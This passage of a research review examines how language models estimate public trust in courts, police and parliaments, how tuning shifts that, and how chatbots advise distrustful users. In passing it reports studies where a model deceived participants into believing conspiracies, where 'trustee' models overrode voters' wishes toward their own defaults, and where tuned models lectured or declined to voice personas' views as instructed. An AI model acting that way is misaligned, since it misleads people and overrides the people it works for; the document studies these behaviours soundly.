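Tuning clearly changed the answers, but the base models' central position is harder to interpret. A model can land in the centre because it gives moderate answers or because its answers have little to do with the questions. The researchers excluded a fourth family, Mistral Nemo, because its base version always chose whichever option came first. When they reversed the order of the options for the other three, at least 85% of the answers stayed the same. But a model that said "support" to almost everything would also pass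 that check, and it would land near the centre because supporting some policies is liberal and supporting others is conservative.

Another of their results fits this possibility. The base models gave a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers, at least as mixed as the median voter's, while the tuned versions were about as consistent as strong partisans. Tuning may have given the models a lean, or it may have made them better at answering, which revealed a lean already present in the training text. In *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), many of the base models' answers were unclear or unrelated to the question, which made their political scores much less certain than those of tuned models.

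### Which stage of tuning matters

Most of these comparisons can't show whether raters caused the change, because tuning combines example answers, preferences and rules. *Value Drifts* (2025) separates the effects of the first two. The researchers trained a small Llama model on example conversations and then on preferences, recording its stance on topics such as abortion throughout. The examples set the model's stance, and the preferences hardly changed it.

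That result held for three training methods and two popular datasets. People had compared the replies in HH-RLHF, and GPT-4 had scored those in UltraFeedback. Neither dataset changed the model's stance much, so it made little difference whether the raters were human or AI.

This need not conflict with the arithmetic of the police example, because amplification requires pairs of replies that differ in what they say about the subject. If both replies take the same view of abortion and one is better written, raters' choices teach the model about writing. Liu and colleagues trained on pairs that did differ in opinion, and DPO had a strong effect. Commercial preference data could resemble either case, and companies don't publish enough of it for outsiders to tell.

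The evidence from open models thus gives more reason to suspect the example answers than to suspect the raters' comparisons. These answers may come from contractors, company staff or an older chatbot. The Olmo 3 versions that Einwiller and colleagues tested don't show which is responsible, since tuning had no strong overall effect on the models' authoritarianism.

### Partisan lean is not institutional trust

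A model that answers like a strong Democrat doesn't necessarily express more trust in courts, police or parliaments than the public does. In Santurkar and colleagues' study, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden, then president, an approval rating above 99%. This could equally reflect support for the government or a preference for his party, so an auditor could easily mistake one for the other. The party preference would produce strong disapproval of a Republican president.

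Policing is a more direct example. Aldahoul and colleagues tested finished models and found that Mistral Large took liberal positions on healthcare, immigration and abortion but a strongly conservative one on policing, so its overall score would have been a poor guide to its answers about the police. Questions about police policy also differ from questions about trust in the police, since someone can want a larger police budget and still doubt that officers tell the truth.

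*Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) offers a more relevant comparison, between base and tuned versions of six open models. In one study, each model played 1,322 real Americans and, as each person, listed four words describing Democrats and four describing Republicans. GPT-4o then rated the tone of these words and of those the real people had written. The researchers left out one model because it could rarely complete the task.

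The base models described the parties more negatively than people did, but tuning overcorrected, making the descriptions less negative than people's. Tuning also made the models' words less extreme, which moved them further from people on that measure. Real Americans and base models were harsher about Republicans than about Democrats, while the tuned models treated the two parties much more alike.

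Surveys measure public trust in political parties as they do for other institutions, so this is some evidence that tuning can make a model portray an institution too favorably. But the words described a party's supporters, and people may like a party's voters while distrusting its leaders. The Chilean results also point the other way, since tuned models apparently made nearly every synthetic respondent distrust political parties.

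Only one of the comparisons here between base and tuned models includes a question about confidence in a named public body. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, followed Llama 3.1 70B through the tuning stages that produced Tulu 3. Each version answered six World Values Survey questions, one of them about confidence in the government, as respondents from 12 countries. The main results measure accuracy and spread across all six questions, so they don't show whether tuning made the simulated respondents report more confidence in their governments.

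### Kindness and socially desirable answers

Tuning could raise the trust a model expresses in institutions, even if no rater or rule favoured them, by making its answers kinder or more respectable. People do something similar when they give an interviewer the answer that makes them look good, and models do it in personality tests. In 2024 Aadesh Salecha and colleagues found that models described themselves as more outgoing and less anxious when they received more of a test's questions at once. One explanation is that a longer list makes the test easier to recognise.

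Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for a broader version of this tendency. They took 406 questions from the World Values Survey, two American surveys and a study of decision-making, and ranked the answer options for each from least to most benevolent. They then had models answer as people with the traits of real respondents, and compared the models' answers with the respondents' own in six categories, including social desirability, aversion to harm and optimism about fairness.

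Every model's answers were more socially desirable than people's, and all but Grok 4.1 Fast showed more aversion to harm. The average shift in each of these categories was about 0.06, on a measure where one step on a four-point scale counts as 0.25. In the earlier parliament example, a shift of that size would raise the mean by about a quarter of a step, or 0.27 standard deviations. This is a little over half of that example's level shift, so it could matter if it applied to trust.

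It may not apply to trust. The closest category seems to be optimism about fairness, where models' shifts ranged from −0.03 to +0.06, with many near zero. What counts as a respectable answer about institutions also varies. Praising democracy sounds good almost everywhere, but in Greece complaining about parliament is the majority view and carries no social penalty. Rejecting blind obedience also sounds good among educated people in many countries, which may be why Gemini's and GPT-5-mini's synthetic Europeans valued obedience too little.

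Suchecki and Florès suggested that training encourages such answers, and there is now some support for this. Li and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 at five sizes. Tuning made the answers more benevolent at four sizes and slightly less benevolent at the fifth, and the largest model had the largest increase. The study covered only one family of models, and its tuning combined several methods, so the result doesn't show which method was responsible.

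In the three models tested, the bias was largest when a model answered for itself, smaller when it played a person, and smallest when it predicted which option that person would choose. This gives auditors who want to know what the public thinks another reason to ask models for predictions.

### What tuned models are reluctant to express

Models' kindness also limits the range of people they can play. Li and colleagues rewrote their personas to be selfish, antisocial and tolerant of harm. The models' answers became less optimistic about fairness, but their answers on social desirability, aversion to harm and willingness to help others were never less benevolent than the average real person's. A tuned model may therefore play a citizen who thinks the system is unfair more convincingly than one who wants the police to hurt criminals. Authoritarianism scales include questions about that kind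 of aggression, so a model's low score could partly reflect this limit.

Lyman and colleagues found the same reluctance in a simpler test. They asked models to complete the opinion of a person described in a prompt, such as a Christian who says they dislike atheists. About a third of the prompts specified dislike. Base models wrote something negative in about a third of their completions, but tuned models did so in only 9%. The tuned models often lectured the user or spoke as an AI assistant instead, even when instructed not to.

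The difference between base and tuned models varied with the subject. On political parties, they were about equally likely to give an opinion and to match the attitude in the prompt. The difference was among the largest for favourite colours, where tuned models often declined to say anything about people who like orange, and it nearly disappeared for cargo shorts. Auditors have to test whether a synthetic respondent will criticise parliament, because they can't infer this from whether it will criticise an ethnic or religious group.

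One such test would give a model personas that state a low opinion of the courts and then ask how much confidence each persona has in them. If a base model answers "none at all" and its tuned version answers "not very much", tuning has softened the distrust. The auditor should also run the test with personas that state great confidence. If tuning moves those answers towards the middle as well, it is making answers less extreme in general rather than more favourable to the courts.

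### Fewer kinds of answer

Ziaei's results show how much tuning can reduce the variety in a model's answers. In the table, spread is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of people's answers to the same question in the same country. A value of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's. The Western countries are Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, and the others are Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

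| Version | Exact matches with people | Spread, Western countries | Spread, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After training on example answers | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After training on preferences | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Final version | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |

The base model's answers varied too much everywhere. Training on example answers halved the overall spread, mostly by reducing variation outside the West. Later training stages barely changed the spread. *Value Drifts* also found that training on example answers matters more than training on preferences, although the two studies measured different things.

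Tuning barely improved accuracy. Predicting the most common answer to each question for everyone would have been right 52.6% of the time, more often than any of the four versions. Ziaei also reports that the base model matched the distribution of people's answers more closely than any tuned version did. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that base models do relatively well where people disagree.

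The unequal loss between countries isn't inevitable, since Qwen 3.5 9B had almost no gap between Western and other countries, although most of the other tuned models Ziaei tested had the same gap. Ziaei suggests that limited training text about some countries contributes to the gap, but didn't measure this. If so, the gap would come from both training text and tuning, because tuning would remove the most variety for the countries the base model had learned least about.

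Some of the lost variety may remain in the model even when it doesn't appear in the answers given for individuals. When GPT-4o played respondents who were asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, it gave the same answer for everyone. Kenyans' actual answers averaged 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10. Asking GPT-4o for percentages and drawing answers from them restored the variety on this question, but the share of exact matches fell by 12 points.

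A model that gives everyone the majority answer understates trust in a body that most people distrust, as with political parties in Chile, and would overstate trust in one that most people trust. This loss of variety can therefore look like a bias for or against institutions, depending on the country. In a distrustful country, it could hide a real pro-institutional bias of a few points.

### Testing trust at each stage

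An auditor can measure trust directly with model families such as Olmo 3 and Tulu 3, whose developers release a version from each training stage. The auditor should ask each version to estimate the share of people who trust parliament, the courts and the police in both high-trust and low-trust countries, and then to play synthetic respondents answering the same questions. The auditor should report level shift and spread separately for each stage.

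To compare base and tuned models fairly, the auditor can give both the same prompt, beginning with a few completed survey questions on unrelated subjects so that the base model continues in the right format. The audit should also include some questions with known answers, such as the share of people in a country who are over 65. If the base model gets those wrong too, its estimates of trust reveal little about what it learned from its training text.

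If the error first appears after preference training, the auditor can repeat that stage twice, once without the pairs about public bodies and once with the preferences in those pairs reversed. If the level shift disappears in the first run and changes sign in the second, those preferences caused it. If it stays the same in both, the cause is more likely to be the general style that raters reward, or something the model learned earlier.

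For their private models, companies could run these tests themselves and publish the level shift at each stage without releasing the weights.

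## Correcting an estimate of public opinion, or giving it up

A researcher who finds that a model misestimates public trust in the courts can change the prompt, train the model further, or interview some people and adjust the estimate. The error may be in the average level of trust, in how widely opinions vary, or both, and most corrections help with only one of the two.

### Naming the country

Naming the country in the prompt is easy. Wedgwood and colleagues found that asking how someone from that country would answer usually works best, but the benefit depends on the subject. Asking this way brought GPT-5.4's answers about religion and science closer to people's by 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen3 improved by the same amount on religion and science, but its answers moved slightly away from people's on democracy and government (by 0.014) and on trust and institutions (by 0.022).

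Naming the country also improved GPT-5.4's answers for Britain, Canada and the United States by only 0.010 to 0.025. Models seem to capture broad contrasts, such as how much more religious Jordan is than Britain, better than finer differences between similar countries.

Switching to a model built for the local language didn't help. When the models were asked for forecasts, the answers from the Arabic model Jais moved further from people's answers in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, while those from all four general models moved closer.

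### Describing what people value

If a country has already been surveyed, researchers can use the results to describe its people to a language model. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, started from ten World Values Survey items on attitudes to subjects such as religion, authority and family. They turned each possible answer into a sentence beginning with "You", and built each persona from the sentences that matched one real respondent's answers. For each persona, the model gives a probability for every possible answer to a new question. The average of these probabilities over many personas is the estimate for the country.

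Abels and colleagues tested 12 models in ten countries, including Sweden, Ghana, Jordan and Moldova, on 35 other questions. Eight of these ask about confidence in institutions such as the courts, the police, parliament and the government, and four ask people to rate democracy, a strong leader, rule by experts and army rule. In most combinations of model and country, the value personas gave a more accurate average than naming the country or describing people's backgrounds. Accuracy improved most in countries that models otherwise get badly wrong, such as Ghana. Abels and colleagues don't report results for the confidence questions separately, so the improvement may be smaller on those questions, as it was in Wedgwood and colleagues' study.

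Adding attitudes to a persona can also backfire, as the line about following rules did for obedience in the study by Suchecki and Florès. Abels and colleagues tried to prevent this by wording each sentence to discourage wider conclusions, so that a persona who opposes homosexuality, for example, wouldn't automatically become conservative about everything else. Personas without this precaution were less accurate. But none of the 35 questions measured deference to authority, so nobody knows whether the precaution would have prevented the errors on obedience.

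### Widening the answers

The value personas improved the average, but the models' answers still varied much less than people's. Abels and colleagues therefore added a step that spreads out the answers without changing their mean. They raise each option's probability to the power 1/T, with T above 1 to make the probabilities more equal. Because this can shift the mean, they then multiply each result by exp(βr), where r is the option's score, and choose the β that restores the original mean.

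The table applies this to the invented parliament example used earlier, with T set to 2.5.

| Answer | People | Model | Model after widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 5% | 2% | 11% |
| Quite a lot | 25% | 48% | 39% |
| Not very much | 40% | 45% | 36% |
| None at all | 30% | 5% | 14% |
| Mean score | 2.05 | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| Variance | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.76 |

The variance now almost matches people's, but the model still puts half the public on the favourable side, when the real share is 30%. Its mean is 0.42 too high, and dividing that by the human standard deviation of 0.86 gives a level shift of 0.49. The model also overestimates how many people have a great deal of confidence and underestimates how many have none. In the study, widening brought the spread of answers much closer to people's, but choosing T required human answers to other questions.

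Matching the human totals on every question doesn't make synthetic respondents realistic. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared synthetic and real respondents by their whole sets of answers to 100 World Values Survey questions. For the Americans who were hardest to match, the closest synthetic respondent was 20% to 28% further away than the closest other real person. Adjusting every question to match the human totals reduced this excess distance to between 13% and 15%. With a statistical model fitted to the same people's answers, it was only 4%.

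### Predicting from a person's other answers

Another approach is to ask people some questions and have the model predict their answers to the rest. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, tested this with a telephone survey from after Taiwan's January 2024 election. For each of about 600 people, they gave three open models five background traits and 28 answers, and had the models predict the person's answers to 14 other questions.

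The best language model was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 46.6% for always choosing the most common answer. A random forest, a standard statistical method, was right 58.3% of the time when trained on other respondents' answers.

The three models averaged 60% on trust in the executive branch and in political parties, compared with 64% for the random forest. They averaged 47% on whether a strong leader free of parliament and elections would be good, compared with 51% for the random forest. Ku and colleagues don't publish the share of people who gave the most common answer to each question, so the models may have done no better on these questions than predicting that answer for everyone.

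The models' answers to the question about a strong leader varied far too little, with a standard deviation between 32% and 46% of that of people's answers. The random forest's answers varied even less, at 20%, so the problem isn't limited to language models. When the available information reveals little about a person, a method designed for accuracy will predict an answer close to the average.

The prompts also included the real population's distribution of answers. The study therefore doesn't show whether the models would get the level of trust right without it, and a researcher couldn't use the same prompt for a question that nobody has asked before.

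Ku and colleagues also tested versions of the models that they had altered to remove the tendency to refuse requests. If safety training were suppressing unusual opinions, this change should have made the answers more varied. Answers became slightly more varied in one model and less varied in the other two, and none of the models became more accurate.

### Training on survey results

To train a model on survey results, a researcher needs thousands of human answers and a version of the model they can modify. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, built a dataset called SubPOP from 3,229 Pew questions and the answers of 22 American groups. They trained models to reproduce the percentage of each group that chose each option, which is meant to correct both the average answer and the spread of answers.

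They then tested the models on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which the training hadn't included. For Llama 3 70B, the average Wasserstein distance from people's answers fell from 0.160 to 0.096. The distance would have been 0.208 for an even split across the answer options. A second sample of the same public would have differed by 0.033, so training removed about half of the avoidable error, averaged over questions on many topics.

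A later test was less encouraging. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used a Pew question about how well Supreme Court justices keep their political views out of major decisions. On a scale from 1 (excellent) to 4 (poor), 643 Americans gave an average answer of 3.57. Models trained on SubPOP missed this average by 33%, slightly more than the 31% error of models given only people's background traits.

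Errors this large must mean that the models rated the justices too favourably. If every synthetic American had answered "poor", the harshest option, the average would have been off by only 12%. This fits a bias in favour of institutions, but an even split across the four options would also be off by 30%, so the models may just have known little about the question. The scoring is uncertain too, because the study reports a 62% error for random answers, about twice what random choice should produce.

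Training on individual answers can improve a model's accuracy while narrowing the spread of its answers. Ziaei also trained a version of Tulu 3 on 15 other World Values Survey questions, then gave it the same six-question test as the earlier versions. Exact matches rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, but the spread fell from 64% to 50% of the human level. In Nigeria, the spread was only 11% of the human level, compared with 70% to 87% in the five Western countries.

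Making the model's choice of words more random barely changed the spread of its answers. Ziaei tried rewarding a smaller model's answers according to how common they were among people, but the spread shrank further because always giving the most common answer earned the highest reward. Taking 5% of the answers from a model with no survey training helped more. In a separate test, this raised the overall spread from 51% to 62%, though Nigeria's reached only 36%.

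*Demographic Pluralism* (2026) describes another method, which leaves the language model unchanged and learns how to combine several simulated agents for each country. According to the paper, this method can predict answers to new questions only for countries where it has already learned from human answers.

### Correcting with a few hundred interviews

A researcher can also leave the model as it is and measure its error, a method statisticians call prediction-powered inference. Suppose a model simulates 10,000 respondents whose traits match a country's census, and 46% of them trust the courts. The researcher puts the same question to 400 randomly chosen real people and has the model predict each person's answer. The model predicts that 47% of them trust the courts, but only 31% say they do. Its predictions are 16 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the country is 46 − 16, or 30%.

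The interviews measure the model's bias, so the correction removes it on average, however large it is. But the corrected estimate can be less precise than the estimate from the interviews alone. The 31% estimate from interviews with 400 people has a margin of error of 4.5 points. If the model's predictions correlate with people's answers at 0.28, as Gemini's did in the European study by Suchecki and Florès, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 5.7 points.

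The margin grows because the correction depends on the difference between each person's real and predicted answers. The variance of the real answers is 0.214 and that of the predictions is 0.249. The variance of the difference is the sum of these, minus twice the correlation times the two standard deviations:

0.214 + 0.249 − 2 × 0.28 × 0.463 × 0.499 = 0.334

Since 0.334 is larger than 0.214, subtracting the predictions added more noise than it removed. The full correction would be less noisy than the interviews alone only if the correlation exceeded about 0.56.

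A better method gives the model less weight. The researcher multiplies both of the model's percentages by a number λ between 0 and 1, so the estimate becomes 31 + λ × (46 − 47). Here, a λ of about 0.25 gives the most precise estimate. The final column of the table shows how many ordinary interviews would give the same precision.

| Method | Estimate | Margin of error, in points | Equivalent interviews |
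|---|---|---|---|
| 400 interviews alone | 31% | 4.5 | 400 |
| Full correction | 30% | 5.7 | about 250 |
| Weighted correction | 30.8% | 4.4 | about 430 |

Using the model therefore improves the estimate about as much as interviewing 8% more people would, or a little over 30. The 10,000 synthetic answers alone would have a margin of error of only about one point, so a figure about 15 points too high would look very precise.

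### Why weak predictions add so little

Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, explain that the gain arises because the interviews only have to capture the variation in opinion that the model can't predict. If the model predicts a share R² of the variation, n interviews are about as informative as n / (1 − R²) interviews without the model.

A correlation of 0.28 gives an R² of 0.078, so synthetic respondents can add at most 8.5% to the value of the interviews, however many the researcher uses. Doubling that value would take a correlation of about 0.71. A model that predicts the same answer for everybody, as some apparently did for political parties in Chile, adds nothing, because its two percentages are identical and cancel out.

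Gains in practice have often been smaller than in the example. Wei and Zhu applied the method to 37 opinion questions from the 2022 General Social Survey. On average, using the best language model helped as much as conducting 2.8% more interviews, while using statistical models trained on earlier years of the survey helped as much as conducting 7.5% more.

Krsteski and colleagues applied it to the Supreme Court question with 100 human answers. Full correction made those answers worth between 24% and 62% less, depending on how they prompted or trained the model. The best weighting made them worth 1% to 3% more. The average λ was only 0.05, so the corrected estimates came almost entirely from the human answers.

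### What the correction can miss

A correction for the whole public can make the estimate for a particular group worse. When Krsteski and colleagues corrected estimates of how many calories Americans eat, the error shrank in six of seven groups but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. The same would happen if a model overstated men's trust in the courts but estimated women's correctly, because the correction would lower both estimates.

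The method also assumes that the people who answer represent those who don't. In the earlier example, refusals raised measured trust in the government from 40% to 50%. If a model correctly predicted 40% for both the public and the people interviewed, the method would wrongly raise its estimate to 50%.

Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, used simulations to test their method of weighting respondents using the traits of everyone the researcher invited, including those who refused. The method worked when those traits explained who answered. When refusal depended on the answers people would have given, its 95% intervals contained the true value in at most 0.2% of the simulations. Refusing an interview out of distrust is likely such a case.

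### When to use an estimate and when to drop it

Tigre and Souto sort synthetic estimates into those to trust, those to correct and those to abandon. For attitudes toward institutions, the choice depends on what the researcher will use the estimate for and which human answers are available.

A language model's uncorrected answers are acceptable for drafting a survey, but the researcher shouldn't publish the percentages. The answers can help a researcher notice a confusing question, test the analysis or guess which groups will need extra interviews. Mistakes at this stage do little harm because real people will answer the final questions.

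One way to check a model without human data is to see whether its estimate for a whole population lies between its estimates for men and women. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) tested this by asking models how harmful people would find claims on divisive topics such as abortion. Only 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt met the standard of consistency on at least 80% of claims. Failing such a test is a good reason to drop an estimate, but a model can pass even if its estimates for men, women and the whole population are all wrong.

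Any figure that the researcher will publish, compare between groups or use for a decision needs human data. The interviews should be recent, sample the same public and use the same wording. The researcher should calculate λ from them and report the interview-only estimate beside the corrected one. If λ is close to zero, the interviews alone are enough. Even the 8% gain in the example may not be worth the cost of more than 10,000 model predictions.

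A researcher who also wants to train the model should still use most of the human answers for the correction. With 1,000 answers about diet, Krsteski and colleagues got the smallest error by using 20% for training and 80% for correction. The same answers can't be used for both, because the model would look more accurate on people it had learned from. If a survey has several questions, the researcher also has to divide the interviews between them, and *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) covers how to do this before any human answers arrive.

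The researcher should drop the model's estimate for a new question unless some people have answered that question. Tigre and Souto cite a test by Morris and colleagues in which synthetic answers came within about 4 points on a frequently polled question but missed by 10 to 18 points on new questions about immigration. Once the researcher has some interviews, a language model may be more useful for a new question than for an old one, because a statistical model has no earlier answers to learn from. Wei and Zhu found that GPT-5-mini predicted people's self-rated health roughly as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 respondents, but attitudes to courts may be harder to predict.

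Small groups need enough interviews of their own. If 20 of the 400 people belong to an ethnic minority and 31% of them trust the courts, the margin of error for that group is about 20 points. With the same correlation, using the model would only reduce it to about 19.5, so the researcher still couldn't tell whether the minority trusts the courts more or less than everyone else. The researcher should drop the estimate for that group until there are enough interviews.

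The hardest cases are countries without reliable surveys. Value personas require real respondents from the country, the Taiwanese method requires people's answers to other questions, and the correction requires a random sample. A model trained on other countries' surveys can still produce an estimate, but nobody can measure its error. Where people are afraid to answer honestly, correcting the estimate would only move it towards what they tell interviewers.

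A researcher could test a method by withholding a similar country's survey data and checking how well the method estimates them. But success in Ghana would be weak evidence that the method works in Turkmenistan. Without reliable survey answers from the country itself, the researcher should report that the level of trust is unknown.

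## Answering people who distrust institutions or live under authoritarian rule

Even a perfect estimate of public opinion wouldn't determine how a chatbot should answer most people who ask about public institutions. Companies that promise to align a model with the public could mean that the model should describe what people think, give advice that suits them, or share the majority's views, and each of these goals has to be judged by a different standard.

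A model should describe public opinion accurately. When it gives advice, it should respect the user's reasons by weighing them as possible evidence and leaving the decision to the user. The developer is responsible for choosing and defending what the model itself endorses, and a survey can't settle that choice. A model can accurately report how many Greeks approve of a strong leader unconstrained by parliament and elections without favouring such a leader, even if most Greeks approve.

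### A user who won't call the police

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot what to do after someone broke into her flat. She won't go to the police because they ignored her when she reported a theft last year, and they keep stopping her brother for no clear reason.

When a burglary victim won't go to the police, a model might still repeat the official advice to report the crime, get a reference number and wait for an officer. The advice isn't false, but it doesn't address her reasons for not reporting, and she may close the chat without learning how to secure her door.

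Another reply tells her that the police are useless and she is right to stay away. This may feel supportive, but it treats her family's bad experiences as a general fact about the police. It could also cost her money, because insurers often want a police reference number before they pay for stolen goods.

A better reply starts with whether she is safe, because her decision is different if the burglar might come back. It then addresses each of her reasons. She is probably right that a report won't get her belongings back, because police in many countries solve only a small share of burglaries. The way officers treat her brother is a more serious concern, since a report could bring those officers to her home. A report still has some value if she needs to claim on insurance.

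The reply can also offer choices that don't depend on trusting the police. She could photograph the damage, change the locks, warn her neighbours and ask the insurer what other proof it accepts. If she decides she needs the reference number, she may be able to report online, or ask a lawyer or a victims' charity to deal with the police for her. An independent complaints body might look into last year's theft. Not every country has all of these, so the model should make clear which ones it isn't sure about.

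Survey figures are very little help to a woman who wants to know whether her distrust of the police is justified. If she lived in Greece, where about half of people have confidence in the police, the figures would show only that her distrust is common. Local records of solved burglaries and upheld complaints would be more useful.

A model's advice to a burglary victim who distrusts the police should depend on her circumstances. If she has no residence permit and the local police pass names to the immigration authorities, reporting the burglary could do her far more harm than the burglary did. If someone is threatening to kill her, the model should urge her much more strongly to get emergency help, even from an institution she distrusts. An auditor can test this by changing only the user's reasons for distrust. If the model gives the same reassurance to someone whom officers have beaten and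 someone they kept waiting on the phone, its advice doesn't take those reasons into account.

### Whether distrustful people trust chatbots

People who distrust institutions often distrust chatbots too. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a Taiwanese study in which people with little trust in government and companies also had less trust in AI, and reports a similar pattern across countries.

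*Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) surveyed 405 people in mainland China who used both Chinese and foreign chatbots. Participants rated DeepSeek and ChatGPT from 1 to 5 on competence and on emotional trust, such as willingness to share worries. In the table, low and high institutional trust mean one standard deviation below and above the average.

| Institutional trust | DeepSeek, competence | ChatGPT, competence | DeepSeek, emotional trust | ChatGPT, emotional trust |
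|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.36 | 3.38 | 3.20 | 3.11 |
| High | 3.81 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.25 |

People with low institutional trust rated both ChatGPT and DeepSeek lower than other users did. Their preference for DeepSeek was also much weaker, though they didn't clearly prefer ChatGPT. The sample was mostly young and came from an online panel. The questions on institutions were about how the government handles AI, so the answers may not apply to courts or police. Some respondents may also have hidden their distrust of the government (preference falsification).

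Some people use chatbots to check sources they doubt. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that a third of those who get news from chatbots ask them how reliable a source is. This use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. But national rankings can't show whether the most distrustful individuals are the ones asking. Only 20% of people trust news from chatbots, though 44% of chatbot users do, compared with 17% of everyone else.

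People who already use chatbots may take their advice seriously. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults. They found that 69% trusted chatbots at least somewhat on legal matters and 71% on public services. On both subjects, respondents trusted chatbots more than newspapers and television but less than experts or online search. Regular users had at least three times the odds of trusting them. These figures may be too high for Britain as a whole, because the participants came from an online panel and 93% had already used a chatbot. Enock and Margetts didn't ask about confidence in public bodies, so their survey can't show whether people who avoid the police ask a chatbot instead.

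### Conversations that change conspiracy beliefs

Chatbots can weaken some kinds of distrust. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which tailored its evidence to each person. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A 20% fall would take someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, so a typical strong believer would have more doubts but still lean towards the theory.

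The method also works on new events, when less evidence is available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes experiments in the days after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump (472 participants) and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk (1,042 participants). All participants held conspiratorial views about the event. Those who discussed these views with a model ended up believing them less than people who read a fact sheet or talked with a model about something else. Evidence that the discussions affected other conspiracy beliefs one to two months later was weaker and depended on the analysis.

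Facts seem to matter more than friendliness. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that the conversations still worked when researchers told participants that the AI was trying to persuade them, halved the length of its replies or replaced the exchange with a single tailored message. The effect shrank greatly only when they told the model to persuade without facts and arguments. An earlier version of the paper, *Just the facts*, tested eight variations on 1,297 people. For the woman with the broken door, this suggests that a chatbot would need to offer evidence about what a police report would achieve, not just sympathy. It also suggests that a company can disclose a chatbot's aim with little loss of effect.

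Whether people know they are talking to an AI may also matter. According to Carnegie Mellon University, a 2025 study found that the conversations reduced belief whether the researchers presented the model as an AI or as a human. But the supplement to *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* shows that belief fell by about 7 points under the AI label and about 13 under the human one. Telling distrustful users that they are talking to an AI may therefore make the conversations somewhat less persuasive, at least on health.

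All this is useful only if the distrust is mistaken. Distrust is warranted when good evidence suggests that an institution will fail at its task or mistreat the person relying on it. A person can be right to expect nothing from the police after a burglary and wrong to think that election officials secretly changed millions of votes, a claim that recounts and court cases can test. In Hopkins, Costello and colleagues' *Dialogues on Democracy*, the study closest to institutional trust, the conversations reduced inaccurate beliefs of that kind. Some conspiracies involving public bodies are real, and a chatbot that talked people out of believing in those would be protecting the officials responsible.

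A change of mind doesn't show that the model was right. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,724 Americans, each of whom chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory, and found that it could persuade people in either direction. Participants the model had deceived then had a second conversation in which it corrected its false claims.

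A company that wants to use such conversations to restore trust should therefore test them on matched cases, such as a proven police cover-up and a baseless rumour about the same force. Belief in the rumour should fall, while belief in the cover-up should hold steady or rise. If both fall, the model is making people less suspicious of the police regardless of the evidence.

### A user's wishes and a user's interests

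An assistant that drafts letters or makes decisions for the woman could do what she asks or what it judges best for her. Political theorists call a representative who follows instructions a delegate and one who uses their own judgement a trustee. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two roles using four models and 100 invented American voters.

As a delegate, the model predicted how each voter would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it estimated how good a yes or no vote would be for that person, often by giving scores from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods. The researchers then combined the scores, multiplying each period's score by a further factor of α, a number between 0 and 1:

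total = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

Suppose a yes vote scores 30 in the first period, 50 in the second and 60 in each of the other four, while a no vote scores 50 in every period. With α at 1, yes wins by 320 to 300. With α at 0.5, later periods count for much less, and no wins by about 98 to 83.

Each model also had a default position, the vote it gave without a voter profile. On contested policies such as immigration and healthcare, trustees that gave weight to the long term moved towards this default. For GPT-4o, the share of votes matching the default rose from 63% to 83%. The table shows the same share for different voters, averaged across models.

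| Invented voters | Delegate | Long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

The trustee changed Republicans' votes most, because their predicted votes differed most from the model's own. The study doesn't cover trust in institutions, but a model that favours official channels might overrule distrustful users in the same way.

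Trustees did better on questions where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and the safety of genetically modified food. The share of Republican profiles' votes that matched the experts rose from 68% to 87%. The gain may also be real on some contested policies, since a poorer voter might well benefit from the free healthcare that the model chose, but nobody can check this because the voters are invented.

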